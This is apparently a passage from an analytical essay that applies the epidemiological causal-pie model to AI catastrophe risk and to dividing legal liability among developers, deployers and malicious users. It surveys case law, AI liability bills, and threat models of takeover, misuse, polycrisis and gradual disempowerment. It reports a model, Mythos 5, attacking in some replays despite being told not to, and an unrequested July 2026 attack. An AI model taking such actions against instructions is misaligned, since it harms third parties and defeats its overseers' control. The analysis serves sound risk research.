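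No relative risk is available for most harms from AI, but replays of an incident may be better evidence. A court that trusted the replays of the July 2026 attack, for example, could find a probability of about 88% that the lack of an explicit ban was a but-for cause. Such evidence depends on someone keeping the records. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that US states could adopt, would require developers to keep logs and test results for at least six years. If the relevant records were missing, the court could assume that their contents were unfavorable to the developer.

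### Dividing the damages

Finding that someone caused a harm doesn't settle whether they must pay, or how much. Hart and Honoré argued that a person's free and deliberate act usually relieves those who acted earlier of responsibility, so someone who leaves a gun unattended may not be responsible for a murder another person commits with it. Arnold (2023) warned in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate on behalf of a legal research institute, that courts may treat a malicious user's act in this way. The developer would then owe nothing, even if its carelessness was a necessary element of the attack, and the victim could sue only a criminal with little money.

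Suppose the court holds all three parties in the hospital case responsible for a loss of $10 million. In the version where the attack needed both the program and the password, each party is a but-for cause of the entire loss, so each has a causal share of 100%. These shares total 300%, but the hospital should get only $10 million, not $30 million. The parties' shares of the damages must total 100%, and the judge can't use the causal shares to decide how much each party should pay, because they are all 100%.

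Courts therefore divide responsibility on other grounds. In England, a judge deciding how much one wrongdoer must repay another looks for a "just and equitable" division that takes account of each one's responsibility, including how badly each behaved. Suppose a judge assigns 60% of the fault to the user, 25% to the developer and 15% to the deployer, and the user has no money.

| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Hospital receives |
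|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Joint and several liability, before the defendants settle up | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability, after they settle up | $6.25 million | $3.75 million | $10 million |

Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share, so the hospital bears the loss that the user can't cover. Under joint and several liability, each party owes the full amount, so the hospital can collect everything from the developer, which can then claim a contribution from the deployer. The last row assumes that the developer and deployer split the user's share in proportion to their own faults, a rule that not every jurisdiction has. Both rules treat causation the same way, but they differ over who should bear the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay.

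British courts have argued over these rules in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), workers had breathed asbestos while working for several careless employers in turn. Scientists could not tell whose asbestos was responsible, so no worker could prove a case against any one of them. The House of Lords decided that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk.

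Four years later, in Barker v Corus, the same court considered how much such an employer owed. One worker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies, one of which had since become insolvent, and while self-employed. The Lords held that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within three months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma and made each employer liable for the full amount. In Sienkiewicz v Greif (2011), a factory had to pay in full even though it had raised a woman's risk by 18%, far short of doubling it.

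Barker still applies to other diseases. In Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks (2016), six employers were together responsible for 35.2% of the asbestos that a man with lung cancer had breathed, so they paid 35.2% of the full damages of £175,000, or £61,600. Courts can divide damages this way because asbestos exposure can be measured. The hospital case has no common unit for measuring a skipped test and an exposed password.

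### What current AI proposals would do

Lawmakers disagree over whether a developer should be responsible for what malicious users do. The Fulcrum describes a US federal policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would instead give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

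Since the summer's incidents, attention has shifted to what AI agents do without being asked. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

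*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, which would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a rule fits the July attack, which nobody had asked for. The hospital case is harder because the model did what the user wanted but not what its developer wanted, so whether its action was "unintended" depends on whose intention counts. Defining misalignment involves the same difficulty.

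Three proposals deal directly with several contributors. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin, would make a developer and a deployer who both contributed jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability is an odd match for a "portion" of the harm. If both contributions were necessary, each caused the whole harm, so the "portion" is all of it and the phrase changes nothing. A judge who read "portion" as a fraction would need a basis other than causation for setting it.

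The bill is clearer about what happens when a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer would then be liable in its place, which could well matter. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* recounts that a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed against its developer, Character.AI. The claimant, whose teenage son had killed himself, also sued Google, and the judge allowed claims against it too. The case settled without a jury dividing the blame. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy.

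Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, developers, distributors and deployers would all be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their conduct was a proximate cause. Those who paid could recover money from the others according to "proportionate causal contribution". That standard alone could not divide liability in the hospital case, because the whole harm depended on each defendant's conduct. But courts would also have to consider each defendant's access to information about the risks and how close its actions were to the harm. Those factors can differ between defendants whose conduct was equally necessary, so they would probably determine most of the division.

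A developer could avoid liability under this bill by proving that someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning would not qualify as such an alteration, nor would a change the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that published a model's weights might therefore still be liable after a terrorist removed the safeguards.

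The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would cover the worst harms, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. It would impose strict liability, so the developer would pay even if it was not careless. Kahn notes that the law in many places already treats keepers of tigers this way. All the frontier developers in the model's chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, while deployers and ordinary users would be liable only under other laws.

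Under strict liability, a court does not have to find fault, but it must still find that the model caused the harm. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into competing with their own customers.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for rules on who is responsible along the AI supply chain. The EU's new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a manufacturer owes an injured person the same amount even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Under that rule, the malicious user's role would not reduce what the developer owes.

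### When no court is left

These rules all depend on somebody being able to sue afterwards. An AI catastrophe might leave no functioning courts, no company to pay and perhaps nobody left to sue. Even if courts survived, no company could pay for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A developer can lose at most everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times or a million times that amount.

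One answer is to act earlier. Arnold proposed that Congress time legal duties according to how well a harm can be contained and remedied. The law would encourage quick detection and repair of harms that people can put right, and impose heavier duties beforehand where they can't, as with the results of uncontrolled model behaviour. The SAFE AI Act includes measures that can be used before anyone is harmed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

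The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using lawsuits over smaller accidents to charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. Suppose a reckless way of building AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a court would value each life at $1 million. The expected harm is then $8 billion. If the same recklessness is likely to lead to 80 ordinary lawsuits, adding $100 million of punitive damages to each would make the developer pay for that risk in advance, since no court could collect after everyone had died. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on them.

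This depends on the dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first, and on judges accepting a guess such as one in a million. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

Charges of this kind don't have to total 100% of the harm, because they are meant to change behaviour rather than compensate anyone. Suppose either of two companies alone could prevent an expected loss of $10 billion by spending $6 billion. If they expect to split the loss, each would have to spend $6 billion to save $5 billion, so neither acts. If each expects to pay the full $10 billion, one of them would save money by preventing the loss. The threatened charges add up to 200% of the harm, which is also the sum of the two companies' attributable fractions.

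## Does the model fit catastrophes that depend on chance and unfold over time?

The causal-pie model assumes that a component is either present or absent, that the outcome either happens or doesn't, and that once a pie is complete the outcome follows "inevitably", as Rothman and Greenland put it. Real disasters don't always fit these assumptions. Malicious users might have a capable AI system, get past the safeguards and release a biological weapon that then fails to spread because of the weather. A loss of human control might take 40 years and have no clear beginning.

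### Is chance only ignorance?

The standard defence is that apparent chance comes from components nobody has listed. If the weapon failed to spread because the weather was wrong, the right weather was a missing component of the misuse pie and belongs under Q₂. Olsen, in *What characterises a useful concept of causation in epidemiology?*, gives the example that turning the key is more likely to start a new car than an old, abandoned one, because the new car more often has everything else it needs.

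Olsen defends this way of thinking mainly because it is useful. It gives researchers a reason to look for the missing slices instead of accepting that luck decides which smokers get cancer. Olsen admits that the existence of unknown causes that would complete the pies for most diseases is so far only a postulate.

Critics object that no evidence could refute the postulate. If someone names every slice of a pie, a single person who has all of them and stays well proves the claim wrong. But if the pie has a slice for unknown factors, its defender can always reply that the person lacked one of those. Kundi (2006), in *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, calls the principle that every disease has a cause metaphysical, though extremely successful. Kundi also complains about people who dismiss a finding on the mere suspicion of confounding, since no finite series of tests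 could refute the suspicion. The same complaint seems fair against the postulate. Tam and Lopman, in *Determinism versus stochasticism*, agree with Olsen that the pies help people think, but find Olsen "rather hasty" in accepting determinism.

Data rarely settle whether an outcome depended on chance or on an unmeasured cause. According to *Multiple sclerosis*, which draws on records of more than 29,000 Canadian patients, chance partly determines which men develop the disease, even among those with susceptible genes and enough exposure to the environmental causes. A determinist can still say that the men who did not develop it lacked some cause that nobody measured.

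AI systems offer a clearer example of chance. When Järviniemi and colleagues told Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays from the same starting point. Such differences are unsurprising because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Software normally generates its random numbers by a fixed rule, so a determinist could reasonably list those numbers as a component, but nobody could use that component to prevent an attack.

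### Pies that only raise the probability

Alternatively, a complete pie could raise the probability of the outcome without guaranteeing it. VanderWeele and Robins (2012) define such pies formally in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, where the same person with the same exposures might or might not fall ill.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures and only two pies. The takeover pie contains misalignment (M) and failed safeguards (S), and the misuse pie contains malicious users (U) and failed safeguards. The takeover pie leads to a catastrophe in 60% of the futures where it is complete, and the misuse pie in 50% of the futures where it is complete. The pies act independently, so where both are complete, no catastrophe happens in 40% × 50%, or 20%, of those futures.

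| Complete pies | Futures | Expected catastrophes | Without M | Without U | Without S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover only | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Misuse only | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Neither | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 100 | 120 | 0 |

The attributable fraction is 90/190 (47%) for misalignment, 70/190 (37%) for malicious users, and 100% for failed safeguards. The three add up to 184%.

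Most of the earlier results still hold. A slice found in every pie has a share of 100%, the joint fraction can't exceed 100%, and each share depends on how common the other slices are. But the effect of overdetermination changes. If complete pies guaranteed a catastrophe, removing misalignment from the 100 futures with both pies would prevent nothing, and misalignment and malicious users would each have a share of 33%. Here the misuse pie doesn't always cause a catastrophe, so removing misalignment lowers the number of catastrophes in those futures from 80 to 50.

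We can get the same fractions from ordinary pies by giving each one an extra slice. Suppose the takeover pie's extra slice is present in 60% of futures and the misuse pie's, independently, in 50%, and that a catastrophe follows whenever a pie is complete. A forecaster can therefore calculate removal shares without deciding whether chance is real.

The choice between adding slices and treating chance as real matters more for a single case. Suppose both pies were complete and a catastrophe happened. With the extra slices, it either would or would not have happened without misalignment, but if chance is real, there may be no definite answer, and we can say only that the risk would have been 50% instead of 80%. The sum of the shares is then no longer a count of but-for causes in actual cases.

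Some tests for shared pies also work when pies only raise the probability of an outcome. One such test showed, from Pearce and Greenland's lung cancer risks, that some people needed both asbestos and smoking to develop the disease. VanderWeele and Robins proved that the conditions that reveal a shared pie in the deterministic model also reveal one in the probabilistic model.

The idea that the outcome begins when the pie is complete doesn't hold for these catastrophes. Their risk also depends on how long the pie stays complete. If a complete takeover pie brings a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, the risk is 40% over 10 years and 92% over 50 years. Repairing the safeguards once the pie had been complete for 10 years would therefore remove more than half of the 50-year risk.

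### Order, dose and feedback

Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, object that the pies don't show the order in which things happen, but Tam and Lopman say the model lets us follow a person from the first exposure to the completed pie. Both have a point, because the slices can be added years apart, but the completed pie looks the same whichever came first. Pearce and Greenland describe someone who smokes from age 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65 and then develops lung cancer. They warn that different orders of exposure, acting through very different mechanisms, can produce the same pattern of risks.

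The order of events can determine whether an AI safeguard works. Suppose thieves want a company's poorly guarded model weights. Better security would prevent the theft if it were in place beforehand, but it wouldn't help once the thieves had a copy. A pie with the slices "weak security" and "thieves" doesn't distinguish improving security before the theft from improving it afterward. We can fix this by including the timing in a slice, as in "security was weak when the thieves tried". But four components can arrive in 24 different orders, so a model in which every order mattered would soon become unmanageable.

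A pie also doesn't show that one component caused another. Race pressure might lead a company to neglect its safeguards, which then fail to stop a takeover. Putting race pressure and failed safeguards side by side in the takeover pie implies that every takeover needs a race, although safeguards can fail for other reasons. It is better to use two layers of pies, in which race pressure and some unknown factors complete a pie for failed safeguards, which are in turn a slice of the takeover pie. Olsen describes such layers, and Suzuki and VanderWeele note in *Mechanisms and uncertainty in randomized controlled trials* that epidemiologists can represent a chain of causes as a series of sufficient causes. They add that even a perfect trial can't reveal the links in the chain without further, untestable assumptions, because randomising the first cause doesn't randomise the later ones.

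Dose is a different problem, because a slice that is either present or absent can't represent a factor that causes more disease in larger amounts. Olsen sees no great difficulty when the dose is a length of time. Someone who drives more miles has more chances to encounter the rain, distraction and braking lorry that complete the pie for a crash. But if a stronger dose has a bigger effect, the model seems to require a different pie for each strength, which Olsen calls "not an attractive thought".

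Safeguards come in degrees too. Suppose malicious users make 100 independent attempts to misuse an AI system.

| Attempts that the safeguards block | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.997% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Raising the blocking rate from 99% to 99.9% would remove 85% of the risk that remains at 99%, and perfect safeguards would remove all of it. So failed safeguards can account for 85% or 100% of the same system's risk, depending on which improvement we consider. Someone who gives a share for a factor that comes in degrees has to say how much of that factor they imagine removing.

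The hardest of these problems is feedback, in which an effect changes its own cause. Vineis and Kriebel give the example of obesity causing heart disease, which then makes people lose weight. Competition between AI companies could work similarly. Suppose two companies both test new models for 12 months, and every year after that each tests for one month less than its rival did the year before. After six years, both test for only six months.

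The effect of removing company A's haste depends on what A does instead. Suppose testing for less than eight months is dangerous. If A stopped undercutting B but still matched B's last figure, both would be testing for nine months after six years and for six months after twelve, which would postpone the danger from year five to year nine. If A stuck to 12 months whatever B did, B would settle at 11, which would prevent the danger. To draw this as pies, we would need a separate slice for each company in each year.

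### Threshold and trigger

Order, dose and feedback all matter for the accumulating risks that Vredenburgh raised, in which society slowly becomes fragile until a shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes these accumulative risks from decisive ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, and traces the fragility to familiar harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions and malicious use. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor can together do irreversible damage.

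This can be drawn as a pie with three slices, low resilience, a shock and unknown factors, but "low resilience" is the total of thousands of events. Suppose, in invented units, that a society becomes fragile once it has suffered 30 units of damage, and that a shock then destroys it. It has suffered 35, of which misinformation did 10. Without the misinformation the total would have been 25, so misinformation was a but-for cause of the collapse. But a single piece of misinformation that did one unit of damage was not a but-for cause, because the other 34 units would still have been enough. If the total had been 45, with misinformation still doing 10, removing all the misinformation would not have prevented the collapse either.

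The shares therefore depend heavily on where the threshold lies. Kasirzadeh says that setting the threshold would require risk assessment, historical evidence, expert judgement and regular monitoring, and leaves its value to other work. A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold can average over several possible values, but the resulting shares will reflect guesses about the threshold more than anything known about misinformation.

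We can remove a particular shock, such as a financial crisis, but a fragile society will eventually meet another. If a serious shock comes every ten years, preventing one only gains about ten years, so the share of the risk we give that shock depends on the end date. Removing a whole category of harm, such as misinformation, makes sense if we say how far it would fall, since people spread misinformation long before AI. Fragility may be the most useful component to remove. For example, a country could keep enough trained staff to run its power grid by hand if AI systems failed, without knowing which harm or shock would otherwise bring it down.

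### Harms that make each other worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers a related route to catastrophe, in which AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. The harms include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. Bales argues that this outcome is plausible enough to deserve more study, but does not predict it. The model assumes that no one comes to dominate the world and that no AI system pursues an insatiable goal, so it can apply even if nothing like the takeover pie is ever complete.

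Whether two harms share a pie can depend on how much damage we count as a catastrophe. For example, cyberattacks alone might do 10 units of damage and disinformation alone another 10, while the two together do 35.

| Damage that counts as a catastrophe | What is enough | Share of each harm when both occur |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | Either harm alone | 0% |
| 30 units | Only both together | 100% |
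| 40 units | Not even both together | No catastrophe to divide |

The harms and their interaction are the same in every row. With a threshold of 8 there are two separate pies, and with a threshold of 30 there is one shared pie. A forecaster who changed the outcome from "a serious disaster" to "an existential catastrophe" could therefore raise each harm's share from 0% to 100%.

What counts as one harm is also partly a choice. Bales points out that we could divide disinformation into what people spread on Monday, on Tuesday and so on, although this would be neither natural nor useful. Dividing it this way would change the list of shares without changing the total risk.

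In the third claim, Bales deliberately leaves open whether the interactions made the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, but concentrates on cases where they make catastrophe much worse or more likely. Someone can therefore accept all three claims and still think that removing any one harm would prevent nothing. Removing one harm would also rarely leave the others unchanged. Fewer cyberattacks, for example, would mean less stolen personal information for blackmail, and perhaps less use of surveillance to catch the attackers.

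### When nobody seizes power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe with no obvious disaster. Governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, that need disappears, and people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. A permanent loss would meet the catastrophe threshold for the four pies.

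The starting point is plausible. Bales, who also takes the disempowerment of humanity seriously, notes that many experts think AI and robots might become able to replace all human labour at a competitive cost.

Critics can object that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If their AI advisers really served them, the advisers would warn them and help them keep control. On this view, the route also needs misalignment or a failure of people to act together, so it is less of a separate danger than it appears. A defender can reply that competition might override the warnings. A country that kept people in charge at great expense could fall behind one that didn't, and that risk could keep every country from stopping first, even if everyone saw the problem coming.

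The model at least helps to state this disagreement, which is about which slices belong in the pie. If the critics are right, misalignment or a failure to cooperate is a necessary part of this route. If the defenders are right, misalignment's share may be close to zero, and better alignment might even speed the process up by making people more willing to hand over decisions.

Finding a cause to remove is harder. If one company refuses to automate, its rivals will take its customers, so that company's automation has a share of roughly zero. Removing AI's ability to replace human work would block the route, but people would lose most of what they want from AI. A rule that kept certain powers in human hands is a more realistic candidate, if enough countries adopted it.

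There is also no clear moment when the pie becomes complete. We could choose the last year in which people could still reverse the change, but they might not recognise that year when it came. Two historians could agree on every event but date the catastrophe 30 years apart, so one might include it in the risk "by the end of 2100" and the other might leave it out.

### What other models add

Engineers often use fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could produce it. They call a set of failures a minimal cut set if it is enough to cause the disaster but would not be enough with any one failure removed. This is the same as a causal pie. The formula for the four routes, D and [(M and S) or (U and S) or (M and U) or W], is already a small fault tree. A larger tree could break each letter into more specific causes, such as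 a particular filter or a tired member of staff. But an ordinary fault tree treats every failure as either present or absent and ignores the order in which failures happen. It also works best when engineers have records of how often each part fails. They may have such records for a pump, but they don't have them for safeguards against an AI system more capable than any yet built.

A Bayesian network shows causes as points joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each point, so it can represent chance, causes that vary by degree, and causes that produce other causes. Carlsmith's six conditional probabilities form a simple network of this kind. Chin's flowcharts could also become Bayesian networks if someone supplied the probabilities.

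An invented example shows why the arrows matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race between AI companies. Misalignment and failed safeguards each have a 60% chance of occurring if there is a race and a 20% chance if there isn't. The two are independent once we know whether there is a race, and a takeover happens if both occur.

| | Misalignment | Failed safeguards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a race | 60% | 60% | 36% |
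| Without a race | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Overall | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Multiplying the overall figures of 40% and 40% would give a risk of 16% instead of 20%, and would miss the effect of the race. Preventing the race would lower the risk from 20% to 4%, so its share is 80%, even though it isn't a slice of the takeover pie.

A causal network needs 16 probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome with four yes-or-no causes, and 625 if each cause has five levels. For AI catastrophe, nearly all of them would be guesses. The usual causal networks also can't contain loops, and they assume that the unmeasured influences on different points are unrelated. Vineis and Kriebel say that epidemiologists frequently find both conditions violated. There is little reason to expect them to hold for AI companies, which watch and copy one another. Drawing a new set of points for each year removes the loops but requires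 many more guesses.

Simulations are the most flexible. Kezios and Hayes-Larson (2023), in *Sufficient component cause simulations*, show how to build one from pies. They choose how common each starting component is, assign the components to 10,000 simulated people, and see who completes a pie for dementia. They repeat this 1,000 times. In one version, low education and an unknown factor complete a pie, and low education raises the risk of dementia by a factor of 1.54. In another, low education has no effect on dementia, but childhood poverty causes both. People with low education still have 1.55 times as much dementia as other people, so the two versions look almost identical until the researchers adjust for poverty.

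Kezios and Hayes-Larson chose their inputs to give a ratio within the range that real studies have found. There is no such figure for AI catastrophe. A programmer could easily simulate the two companies that keep shortening their tests, and add random accidents and new competitors. But the tests get shorter because the model assumes that each company undercuts its rival by a month. If each company instead matched the longer of the two tests, testing would never fall below 12 months. We can't use past catastrophes to learn which rule is closer to the truth.
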